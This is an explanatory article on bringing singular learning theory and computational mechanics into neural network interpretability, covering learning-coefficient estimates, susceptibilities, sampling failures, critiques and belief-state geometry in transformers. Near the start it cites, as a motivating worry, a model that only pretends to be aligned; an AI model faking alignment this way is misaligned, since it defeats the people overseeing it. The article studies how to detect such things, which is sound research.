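# Importing Mature Theories from Physics and Statistics into Neural Network Interpretability

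## What does it mean to import a theory into interpretability, and why try it?

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. In its strictest form, mechanistic interpretability, researchers identify the components and variables that carry out a computation and test them by intervening on the network. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, want a quicker way to give this work a theoretical basis, so they take a mathematical theory developed for another subject and apply it to neural networks. The two imported theories that have progressed furthest are singular learning theory, from Bayesian statistics, and computational mechanics, from the physics of information.

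Importing a theory is appealing because interpretability has many observations and few principles for judging when an explanation will still hold. If a team works out how a language model performs some task, and the developer then trains the model further on new data or replaces it with one of a different design, the team usually has to redo the work to find out whether its explanation still holds. Adam Shai, co-founder of the research group Simplex, told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that the field is often unsure how far its findings apply to untested situations. Paul Riechers, the other founder, added that it lacks a theoretical framework to guide the experiments. Both men have such a framework to offer, so they are not neutral judges, but the gap matters for safety because two models can behave identically on every training example and then behave differently once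 people rely on them. In a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Jesse Hoogland of the research organisation Timaeus gave the standard worrying example of a model that only pretends to be aligned and looks just like one that is.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every possible next token. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Training usually starts from random parameters and changes them in many small steps, each chosen to lower the loss on a small random batch of data. This procedure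 is called stochastic gradient descent. The loss as a function of all the parameters is called the loss landscape, and training moves roughly downhill on it.

The parameters ordinarily stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change from one text to the next. Most large language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers therefore tend to look in the residual stream for what a model has computed about a text. They often use a probe, a simple function fitted to recover some quantity *y* from an activation vector *x*, usually in the linear form *y* ≈ *Wx* + *b*. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but determining whether the network uses it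 requires an intervention.

Singular learning theory is about parameters and the loss landscape. Computational mechanics, as Simplex applies it, is mainly about activations.

### Five steps

Borrowing a vocabulary from physics is easy. A real import has to complete five steps.

1. **Match the theory's objects to parts of a network.** The central object in Simplex's work is the belief state, an optimal observer's probability distribution over the hidden states of whatever produces the data, and Simplex matches each belief state to a location in the residual stream.
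2. **Check the theory's assumptions.** Singular learning theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, while engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, and Hoogland grants that this leaves a gap.
3. **Find a way to measure the theory's quantities.** The local learning coefficient, the main quantity in singular learning theory, measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameters around a solution shrinks as the tolerated loss falls; for a large network researchers have to estimate it.
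4. **Make a prediction that could fail.** Simplex's founders worked out from the structure of some simple training data that a transformer's activations should form a particular fractal, and then looked for it.
5. **Use the result for something.** In a 2024 funding proposal Simplex planned to test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into candidate features, on networks whose correct internal geometry the theory supplies.

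Few imports will pass the second step outright. Simplex wrote in the same proposal that computational mechanics applies most naturally to optimal prediction, and that it does not expect AI systems to be literally optimal. Hoogland handles the equivalent difficulty by deriving predictions for the ideal learner and then checking whether they hold in networks trained in the ordinary way. This is reasonable, and physicists work the same way. But the case for the import then depends mostly on the fourth step, because when the assumptions are known to be false, a good match and a clever measurement count for little until a prediction has been tested in a way that could have shown it wrong.

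### The case for importing

The simplest argument for importing a theory is that someone has already done the mathematics. For years people have disputed whether language models have "world models", often without agreeing on what the phrase means. Riechers pointed out to Filan, in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, that physicists had already built a theory of what a system must remember about the past in order to predict the future. One of its results, a corollary in a paper by Cosma Shalizi and Jim Crutchfield that Riechers dated to about 2001, implies that a system which predicts the next token as well as possible also predicts the entire future as well as possible. An interpretability researcher starting from nothing would have had to work out both the definitions and the result. However, the result assumes that the system predicts the next token as well as possible,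 which is a demanding condition.

A theory can also guide measurement. In transformers trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear probes did poorly when researchers asked whether a square held a black or a white piece, but well when they asked whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Nobody had a principle for deriving the better question in advance. Simplex said in its proposal that its account of residual-stream geometry should explain why one description is linear and the other is not. That was a plan, not a finding, but it illustrates what the founders meant when they told Mahalingam that they could now predict where in a network to look. Shai made a related complaint to Filan that the field has no rigorous benchmark for sparse autoencoders because nobody can say what the correct features are.

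Another argument, and the one that matters most for safety, is that an imported theory may transfer to new models. Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS) made this argument most directly in a 2026 announcement. It said that a method tied only to today's probes may fail after fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) or when a model learns hidden strategies, whereas a method grounded in broad principles of learning and computation has a better chance of carrying over. Riechers told Filan that the same applies to new architectures, because most results in computational mechanics do not concern neural networks and so would not become obsolete if something replaced the transformer.

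This is also where the case is weakest. A theorem that holds for every predictor may reveal very little about any one of them, and the details it leaves out could be the ones that matter for safety. Simplex conceded in its proposal that if important aspects of modern AI systems depend on their particular architectures, its approach will have to work alongside others or, in the worst case, "will not be useful for interpretability".

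The last argument for importing a mature theory is that its experts can then contribute to interpretability. A forum essay, *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research*, urged alignment researchers to consider a theory's maturity and how many people work on it outside AI safety, and to join multi-disciplinary projects rather than invent distinctive theories of their own. There is some evidence that the experts will come. In PrincInt's *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, an account of an April 2026 workshop, the organiser reported that many attendees wanted to collaborate or change direction, but also that many only partly understood what research was possible and that discussion sessions kept turning into seminars. Enthusiasm at the end of a workshop is weaker evidence than a career change. Daniel Murfet gave up tenure in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus,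 and Riechers turned down a tenure-track post in theoretical physics for Simplex.

### The steam-engine analogy

Hoogland uses the history of engineering to argue for theory. In Hoogland's telling, the builders of early steam engines improved them by tinkering, and pushed them to pressures and temperatures that nobody understood. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam packet at Norwich and killed ten people. A select committee of the House of Commons investigated and recommended wrought iron in place of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests before use. It also asked for longer-term research into how gases behave. Thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases followed about two to five decades later.

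In this analogy, better iron corresponds to AI systems that are interpretable by design, safety valves to guardrails, and pressure tests to evaluations for dangerous capabilities. The early gas laws correspond to scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more parameters, data and computing power. On this account, AI still lacks a counterpart to thermodynamics.

Hoogland then extends the comparison to the mathematics. Classical mechanics could not account for heat, so physicists had to add entropy. They found that a system held at a fixed temperature settles where its free energy is lowest. Free energy is *F* = *E* − *TS*, where *E* is energy, *T* is temperature and *S* is entropy. Singular learning theory also has a free energy, which trades off loss against a measure of complexity. This part of the comparison is more than a figure of speech because the two formulas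 share a mathematical form.

The story shows that engineers can get far ahead of theory, and that a theory can supply a quantity that tinkering would not have revealed, although the committee did not need thermodynamics to recommend valves and better iron. The story is a much weaker argument for *importing* a theory, because thermodynamics was developed around heat engines, starting with Sadi Carnot's 1824 essay about them. The precedent therefore supports a theory made for deep learning at least as much as one borrowed from statistics, and it gives no reason to think that singular learning theory is the right candidate.

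The argument for importing a theory could still hold if time is short. Resolution, the organisation that Hoogland and others from Timaeus helped to found in 2026, stated at its launch that superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. Anyone who believes that cannot wait five decades for interpretability to develop its own theory, so a finished one from another field starts to look attractive even if it fits imperfectly.

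### Who pursues the strategy

PIBBSS's own pages describe a broader aim than importing mathematics, although people sometimes credit it with the whole idea. Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded it in 2021 as Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems. Ammann (2022), in *PIBBSS*, gave its purpose as transferring knowledge to alignment from fields that study intelligent behaviour in natural systems. For its first fellowship, in 2022, it sought people from evolutionary biology, linguistics, legal theory and media studies, and statistical mechanics was one entry in a long list. When it advertised for longer-term research affiliates in 2023, singular learning theory appeared once among its examples, alongside army ants and legal tools for reducing AI risk.

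PIBBSS had shifted its emphasis by the time of a funding appeal that ran into January 2025. It wrote that AI lacks a mature science from which engineers could deduce safety properties, and proposed to bring in established academics with deep knowledge of neglected fields. Its two examples of this working were computational mechanics and developmental interpretability, which draws on singular learning theory and studies a network's internal structure through the stages in which it forms during training. The proposal was still a heuristic about whom to recruit. The clearest statement about theory itself came in 2026, when the organization, now called PrincInt, set up PIRAMID, an internal division for statistical physics. In the workshop account, PrincInt based its bet on physicists' record of developing theories and measuring instruments together. It did not claim that its physics-guided approach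 was new, and credited Simplex and Timaeus, among others. PIBBSS (the fellowship keeps the old name) was still inviting neuroscientists and philosophers in its call for a fellowship starting in November 2026.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel recruited researchers to both programmes, which is a reason not to treat them as independent discoveries of the same good idea. PIBBSS, which he advises, credits him with scouting Murfet and so originating developmental interpretability. He also wrote unprompted to Riechers to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers disagreed, because transformers pass information forward through their layers without a loop, while computational mechanics is about processes that unfold in time. Shai, who had met Gietelink Oldenziel separately, had the same doubt. Riechers and Shai changed their minds once they thought of the text itself, read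 token by token, as the process.

Timaeus announced itself in October 2023, with a research agenda that Murfet had established and a grant of $142,000. Simplex followed in 2024. Shai was an experimental neuroscientist who had been training rats at Stanford, and Riechers had a doctorate from Crutchfield's group at the University of California, Davis. Simplex had support from PIBBSS, where Shai was an affiliate, and from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, where Riechers was a scholar. Its early funding was modest, consisting of a seed donation and about $30,000 in commitments through another funder. Simplex later joined the Astera Institute, a research organisation with an endowment of more than $3 billion. In 2026 Astera's *Research Scientist* advertisement described Simplex as one of the institute's research teams, and Astera's *AI Safety* page called it the institute's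 largest safety effort.

The largest change came in June 2026, when the founders of Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, to start a nonprofit. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads its research. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch under the nonprofit's first name, Sequent. Two weeks later, Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a formal verification startup already had that name, and the organisation became Resolution. It aimed to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Resolution then announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, of which $108 million is a base and $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs.

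That is more than a thousand times the grant with which Timaeus began, but not all of it is for singular learning theory. At its launch, Resolution described a portfolio of research bets, all of which could fail. One area is learning theory, which includes both singular learning theory and computational mechanics. Others include game theory and methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

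## What has singular learning theory shown about neural networks?

Classical statistical formulas for how a model learns from a large sample assume that different parameter settings give different predictions. Neural networks break this assumption. Many use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. In these networks, doubling the weights and bias leading into a neuron and halving the weights leading out of it leaves the output unchanged for every input. Other parameters may have no effect on the network's output on the data. A model with such redundancy is called singular, and the classical formulas fail for it. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, supplies replacements.

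### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's theory measures the complexity of a solution by how much room there is around it. Let *K* be the amount by which the loss at some nearby parameters exceeds the loss at the solution, and let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters for which *K* is below ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, and up to logarithmic factors,

*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient or, for a particular solution, the local learning coefficient (LLC). Each time the tolerated loss halves, specifying good enough parameters takes about λ more bits.

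A regular model with *d* parameters has λ = *d*/2. For example, with two parameters and *K*(*u*, *v*) = *u*² + *v*², the region where *K* < ε is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. If instead *K*(*u*, *v*) = (*u* + *v*)², raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount leaves *K* unchanged, so the data constrain only the sum *u* + *v*. The region where *K* < ε is then a strip along the line *u* + *v* = 0. Its width is proportional to √ε and its length, inside any fixed box, hardly depends on ε, so its area shrinks like ε^½ and λ = 1/2.

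### Free energy and predicted stages

A Bayesian learner starts with a spread of belief over all parameter settings and shifts it towards those that fit the data. Watanabe showed that after *n* examples the belief in the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−*F*), where the free energy is approximately

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

and *L* is the loss at the solution. The learner favours the region with the lowest *F*. Between two solutions with equal loss, it favours the one with lower λ.

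When the losses differ, which solution is more probable depends on the amount of data. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 60. After 1,000 examples, A's free energy is about 169 and B's about 505, so almost all the probability is on A. After 100,000 examples, A's is about 10,115 and B's about 9,691, so B is more probable. The free energies are equal where 0.01*n* = 50 log *n*, at *n* of about 54,500. The switch is abrupt, with the odds going from roughly 22,000 to one for A to 22,000 to one for B between about 1,100 examples before that point and 1,100 after it.

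Developmental interpretability takes its main prediction from this calculation. It predicts that learning goes through stages, and that at many of the transitions between them the loss falls while λ rises, as the learner replaces a simple solution with a more accurate one. But the Bayesian calculation describes what changes as the number of examples *n* grows, not as training steps accumulate, so applying the prediction to real training needs a further assumption.

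### Measuring λ in a trained network

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a network with millions of parameters. Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed an estimate based on sampling:

λ̂ = *nβ* ( E[*L*(*w*)] − *L*(*w\**) ).

Here *w\** is the trained network's parameters and E is an average over parameters *w* sampled near them, with probability proportional to exp(−*nβL*(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w\**‖²). β sets how strongly the sampling favors low loss, and γ sets how close the samples stay to *w\**. Researchers usually draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at every step. If the loss is bowl-shaped, each direction in parameter space that the data constrain adds about 1/2 to the estimate, and each unconstrained direction adds nothing.

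Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues used this estimate to look for stages in the training of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, which was trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large text collection. According to Liam Carroll, a member of the team, the result showed that in-context learning, the ability to use information given earlier in a text, emerges in discrete stages that the geometry of the loss landscape reveals. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and then an induction circuit, in which attention heads (parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens) work together to continue a phrase that has appeared before. The LLC curve suggested where the boundaries between stages were, but the team needed other tests to find out what formed in each stage.

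George Wang and colleagues then restricted the estimate to the parameters of one attention head at a time, and called the result the refined LLC. Its curve over training differed between heads with different known functions. The team also used it to find a new circuit, which handles multigrams (tokens that often occur together), though in a model with only 16 heads. Hoogland discussed this finding with Filan in AXRP's *38.2* (2024).

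### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how much some property of a model would respond if the training data changed slightly. Let φ be the property, for example the extra loss that comes from varying one head's parameters while holding the rest fixed. Let ℓ be the loss on one particular token in its context, and *L* the average loss. The susceptibility of φ to that token is

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − *L*],

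where the covariance runs over the same kind of parameter samples. Suppose that the sampled settings that predict this token badly also tend to have a high φ. Giving the token more weight in the data would shift belief away from those settings, so φ would fall. One set of samples therefore gives the predicted response to many different changes in the data, without any retraining.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured how every attention head in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, responded to 780,000 tokens in context. Grouping tokens with similar responses gave 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication and for formatting fell into different clusters, while "will", "must" and "should" fell into the same one. Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in the larger Pythia-70M. This agreement is only mildly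 reassuring, because nobody knows the correct features against which to check either method. Tokens in the same cluster also had similar responses in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but repeating the clustering on those models gave only 241 to 358 clusters. A larger model should distinguish more patterns, and Gordon and colleagues suggest that the number fell because sampling becomes harder as the number of parameters grows.

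If χ predicts how a change in data will alter a model, inverting it gives the data change that would produce a desired alteration. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the relation as dμ = χ dh, where dh is the change in the data and dμ the change in the measured properties, and solve for the smallest dh that gives the desired dμ. In the 3-million-parameter model, they reweighted the tokens most strongly linked to the induction circuit. Setting the tokens' weight to zero almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Multiplying it by four made the heads form sooner, and the models often had three of them where ordinary training gave one or two. These results are less impressive because the tokens are largely repeated phrases, and one might guess that a model that never learns from repetition will not learn to continue it.

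Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. They trained small transformers to tell whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested, using data that fit two rules perfectly. A model could check the nesting or just check that there were as many opening as closing parentheses. Only strings absent from training, such as "))((", reveal which rule it learned. Wang and Murfet found the training examples that most affected the LLC of each solution, generated more like them, and trained 100 new models on each version of the data. On the original data, mean accuracy on the strings absent from training was 0.310. When they added examples predicted to make nesting more complex, all 100 models learned to count and accuracy fell to 0.004. When they added examples predicted to make counting more complex, accuracy rose to 0.497.

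In the last of these results, the added examples were meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, they lowered the LLC of both solutions, the nesting solution's more. The theory still predicted the direction of the effect correctly, because its prediction depends on the difference between the two LLCs.

### The largest models

The largest LLC estimates are for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compares them with how coarsely a model's parameters can be rounded before its loss rises by 0.5. In theory, a solution with more room around it should tolerate coarser rounding. The relationship was close to a straight line over a large range of training checkpoints (*R*² = 0.98). But part of this fit could arise because both quantities change with training time. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that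 the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

The largest model in which susceptibilities have been measured is a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train chatbots to give better ones. Reward models tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted 74,508 training pairs to counter this. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points where style favoured the wrong answer and fell by 14.0 points where it favoured the right one, so overall accuracy barely changed. As a side effect, the model became 44 points worse at preferring a helpful response to an unnecessary refusal where style favoured the right answer. Wang and colleagues traced this to a small class of training pairs and confirmed it with an ablation. Weighting the pairs the same way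 also reduced the bias in a 27-billion-parameter model, but they did not measure susceptibilities in that model. The result is useful and comparable to the best published alternative, though they used the same benchmark to choose the weights and to report the main gain.

### A test against a known circuit

In late 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun published the first comparison between the geometry of a pretrained language model, Pythia-1B, and a mechanism that researchers had identified independently, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They reasoned that if a component contributes more to the model's computation, removing it should change the predictions more, and changing its parameters should raise the loss faster.

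They chose the task of closing nested brackets of several types because the correct algorithm is known. Using interventions and no geometry, they identified a circuit of 26 components. Its five stages encode each bracket, track which ones are still open, identify the type needed next, map it to a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. To check the circuit, they deleted the directions in its activations that track open brackets. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas deleting the same number of random directions left it at about 60%.

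They then measured the geometry around each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks) at 154 checkpoints. Their main result was that changes in a component's Fisher trace, the sum of the loss's curvature in every direction, correlated with changes in the effect of removing that component from one checkpoint to the next. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51 after controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components.

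The Fisher trace and the removal effect do agree, but mostly at the level of the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own removal effect with the median over all components, the correlation was still 0.50. A rise in the Fisher trace is therefore weak evidence that a particular component has become important.

The Fisher trace is also not the LLC. In Ji and colleagues' study, the quantity closest to λ is the number of directions that the data constrain. This count was more specific to each component, with correlations of 0.40 with the component's own removal effect and 0.13 with the median removal effect. But for the 26 circuit components, which an interpretability researcher would most want to follow, the correlation with their own effect was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that once a circuit component has formed, it grows stronger along directions that are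 already constrained, which raises the steepness but not the count.

The results also depend on the data and the units. At the final checkpoint, the ranking of components by LLC estimate had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking by removal on artificial bracket strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Changing the units and size of the parameter perturbations raised these correlations to 0.86 and 0.56. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that a smooth change of coordinates leaves the exact LLC unchanged, so the exact LLC does not depend on units, but the estimates evidently still do.

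### The sampling problem

An LLC estimate is meant to describe the neighbourhood of the trained parameters, but Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampler leaves that neighbourhood. With the reference software's settings, the weights typically ended three to seven times their usual size away from their starting point, and no run finished in the region where the model's predictions are preserved. In a sweep with a weaker pull toward the starting weights, the sampled model's average loss on the closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56. Uniform guessing among all 50,304 tokens would give 10.83, so the sampler had removed most of the model's ability to predict the brackets. With the smaller of the two standard step sizes, at least 21 of 24 LLC estimates were negative, although the true λ cannot be negative.

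This happens because the random noise overwhelms the pull of the loss. Tightening the tether does not help, because a tether strong enough to hold the parameters in place also overwhelms the loss, so the samples reflect only the tether. Ji and colleagues instead drew parameters from a narrow distribution around the trained ones, checked that these draws preserved the predictions, and weighted them by their loss.

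This does not invalidate all earlier results. Urdshals and colleagues used a sampler that adapts its step sizes. The wandering sampler's estimates also tracked the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket, which none of the local measurements did. An estimate can be informative without measuring λ, and for billion-parameter models it is no longer safe to assume that it does.

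### Does the theory explain what networks learn?

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), by Joar Skalse, a researcher who had worked on why networks generalise, disputes the theory's most ambitious use, which is to explain that generalisation. A network with enough parameters to memorise its training data usually finds a solution that also works on new data. The proposed explanation is that Bayesian learning favours solutions with low λ, and that these are simple. Skalse's counterexample is an invented learning machine that fits polynomials using 15 parameters where five would do, arranged so that, on his account, a more complicated polynomial has a lower λ than a simpler one. The machine satisfies the theory's assumptions but should generalise badly from little data. Skalse argued that real networks generalise because of the particular way their parameters map to functions, which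 the theory leaves out.

Murfet answered that λ measures how complex a function is for a given architecture to represent, and was never meant to measure complexity independently of the architecture. He was also unsure which polynomial in the example had the lower λ. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, thought it would help to state openly the gap between what people want from the theory and what it currently covers. I think Murfet's answer concedes Skalse's main point, that low λ explains good generalisation only with a further assumption about the architecture. Skalse thinks this assumption is probably true of neural networks, but that it makes the rest of the theory unnecessary. His argument is not an objection to using the LLC as a measuring tool, and he allowed that the theory might explain sudden changes during training.

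A more common complaint is that engineers do not train networks by Bayesian sampling. Skalse does not share it, because he considers gradient descent similar enough in practice. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling a hypothesis, and offer their retrained models as evidence for it. The complaint matters for predicting the order of the stages, which requires that training itself was Bayesian. It matters less for work like *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which studies a trained network using the Bayesian distribution around it. That method needs good samples from the distribution, however the network was trained.

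A loss curve that stays flat, drops and flattens again is weak evidence that a network has switched between solutions, because simpler processes produce the same shape. Suppose a model multiplies two equal parameters to fit a target *a*, and call their product *s*. Gradient descent on the loss ½(*a* − *s*)² gives d*s*/d*t* = 2*s*(*a* − *s*), the equation for logistic growth. If *s* starts near zero, the loss hardly moves for a long time and then falls quickly, even though no second solution is competing with the first. Defenders of the switching interpretation can answer that they also rely on changes in the LLC and in the network's internals. A sharper test would look for fluctuations in the network's measured properties. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) found, in three kinds of small model, that the spread of a measured property peaks where the Bayesian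 distribution is split between competing configurations. However, these peaks appeared as the temperature changed, not over the course of training.

### Is it singularities, or just thermodynamics?

The physicist's objection is the most serious, though Dmitry Vaintrob, who raises it in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, likes the experiments. He accepts that Watanabe's formulas are exact when the network stays fixed and the data grow without limit. But real networks have so many parameters that the amount of data needed to guarantee the formulas could, in the worst case, be exponential in some power of the number of parameters. The singularity must also be exact. Adding a tiny term to the earlier example, to give *K* = (*u* + *v*)² + 0.000001(*u* − *v*)², changes λ from 1/2 to 1, even though the region still looks like a strip at any tolerance used in practice.

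Vaintrob gives two cases in which he thinks the theory of singularities fails. One is modular addition, which means adding numbers as on a clock face. It is a standard task for studying networks that memorise first and generalise later. Mean-field theory, a competing theory from physics, correctly predicts that each neuron behaves as though its weights were drawn at random from a common distribution. The free energy then depends mainly on a fixed contribution per neuron, which is not a rational number, whereas λ always is.

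The other case, approximating a weight matrix by the product of two smaller ones, has an exact Bayesian answer for comparison. Singular learning theory applies if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and a clear gap separates the rest from zero. In real networks, most singular values decrease gradually, roughly as a power law. Vaintrob reports that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, though he leaves out much of the mathematics.

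He concludes that the successful experiments measure free energy, heat capacity (his name for the LLC estimate) and susceptibility, which any Bayesian learner has whether or not singularities control its behaviour. This seems right about susceptibilities, since the covariance formula also holds for regular models. Ji and colleagues' findings also support him. Inside the region where predictions are preserved, the first correction to ordinary curvature made up a median 0.032% of the estimate at the lowest temperature where they tested it. They also found no gap between constrained and free directions, so the count kept rising as they made the measurement finer, without converging to a value of λ.

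Wang and colleagues report that Elliott and Murfet used singular learning theory to prove that the usual estimate of a susceptibility converges to the right value, so the theory is somewhat useful even where singularities do not appear in the formula. But that proof, too, concerns a limit, and proving convergence is a much smaller achievement than explaining how networks learn.

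## What has computational mechanics shown about neural networks?

Computational mechanics studies what a system must keep track of to predict a process as well as possible. Jim Crutchfield and colleagues developed the theory to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. Two pasts of a process belong to the same causal state if they imply the same probabilities for every future. An optimal predictor needs to remember only which causal state the observed past belongs to.

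### Belief states

Applying this to a neural network requires a model of how its data arise. Simplex uses hidden Markov models, which move between unobserved states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the model but sees only the symbols can do no better than track the belief state. Write it as a row of numbers *b*, one probability for each hidden state, and let *T*ₓ be the table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the process, when in state *i*, emits symbol *x* and moves to state *j*. By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief after seeing *x* is

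*b*′ = *b T*ₓ / (*b T*ₓ **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability the observer had given to *x*, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

*The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) works through a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its hidden states are "0 next", "1 next" and "random bit next", and the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 on each. Suppose the first symbol is 1. The process was either in "1 next", which always emits a 1 and leads to "random bit next", or in "random bit next", which emits a 1 half the time and leads to "0 next". "1 next" is twice as likely, so the observer now has a probability of 2/3 on "random bit next" and 1/3 on "0 next". If the second symbol is also 1, it must have been the random bit, so the observer is certain that a 0 comes next and knows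 the hidden state from then on.

With three hidden states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. With *n* states, the triangle becomes a simplex, its equivalent in *n* − 1 dimensions. The observer of the 0-1-random process can reach only seven points: the centre, the three corners and three points in between. The corners, which the observer keeps visiting, correspond to the causal states. The other four points occur only while the observer is working out where the process is in its cycle.

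With other processes, the observer never becomes certain of the hidden state. One example, Mess3, stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and each symbol has probability 0.85 of matching the state the process arrives in. Each of the three symbols shifts the observer's belief without settling it, and the update for each symbol maps the whole triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. Repeating this for every sequence of symbols produces copies within copies, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal.

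### The founding experiment

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3 without showing it the hidden states. They then computed the correct belief state for every possible input and used linear regression to predict it from the 64-dimensional final residual stream. A two-dimensional projection of the activations reproduced the fractal closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

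Several controls addressed the risk that a regression with 64 inputs can find patterns that are not really there. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and it remained when the regression was fitted to 20% of the data and used to plot the other 80%. When the points of the same fractal were assigned to the wrong inputs, the regression put everything near the centre of the triangle.

The fractal is the weaker part of the evidence. In Mess3, each belief state corresponds to exactly one set of next-symbol probabilities, and a linear formula converts one into the other. A network that predicts the next symbol well must contain those probabilities in some form, so a linear probe cannot show that the network tracks anything beyond those probabilities.

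A revealing test is whether a network distinguishes contexts that have the same next-symbol probabilities but different probabilities for later symbols. In the 0-1-random process, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at the start, after 01, and after 10. But the probability that the next two symbols are both 1 is 1/6 at the start, zero after 01, and 1/4 after 10. A transformer trained only to predict the next symbol has no immediate need to distinguish these contexts, and since it can reread the earlier symbols at the next step, it could in principle work out the difference later.

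Shai and colleagues ran this test on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-symbol probabilities. The theoretical distances between belief states closely matched the distances between their representations in the network (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). Distances between next-symbol probabilities matched much less well (*R*² = 0.31). No single layer contained the whole geometry, which appeared only when they joined the activations of all the layers. This is consistent with the theory, because the final layer has to represent only what determines the next symbol, but it makes the result harder to use, since a researcher who looked at one layer at a time would have missed it.

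### What the theory says about mechanism

Every optimal predictor must carry the information in its belief state, so finding that information in a good predictor may reveal little about how the predictor works. But the theorem does not specify how the information must be represented, and a hand-built transformer solves the two-random-bits task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The fact that trained networks do represent them linearly is therefore a finding about training, though it describes what a network stores, not how the network computes it.

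*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) gives the best explanation of how attention could approximate Bayesian updating. Bayesian updating is sequential, since each new belief depends on the last, whereas an attention head reads all the earlier positions at once and adds up the results. The paper proposes that attention gets as close as it can by starting from the belief an observer would hold with no evidence and adding a separate correction for each earlier symbol, as though that symbol were the only one seen.

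The 0-1-random process shows what this loses. Suppose the model sees two 1s in a row, starting from a probability of 1/3 each for "0 next", "1 next" and "random bit next". The correction for the latest 1 moves 1/3 of the probability from "1 next" to "random bit next". The correction for the earlier 1, carried forward a step, moves 1/3 from "random bit next" to "0 next". Adding both corrections gives 2/3 on "0 next" and 1/3 on "random bit next", but two 1s in a row actually make "0 next" certain.

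In one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, Piotrowski and colleagues found a fractal of this approximate kind after the attention step. The feed-forward step then warped it into the correct one. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability *x*, the correction for a symbol should be multiplied by 1 − 3*x* for each step further into the past, and the attention weights did decay at about that rate. The observed decay helped to suggest the theory, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made in advance would be.

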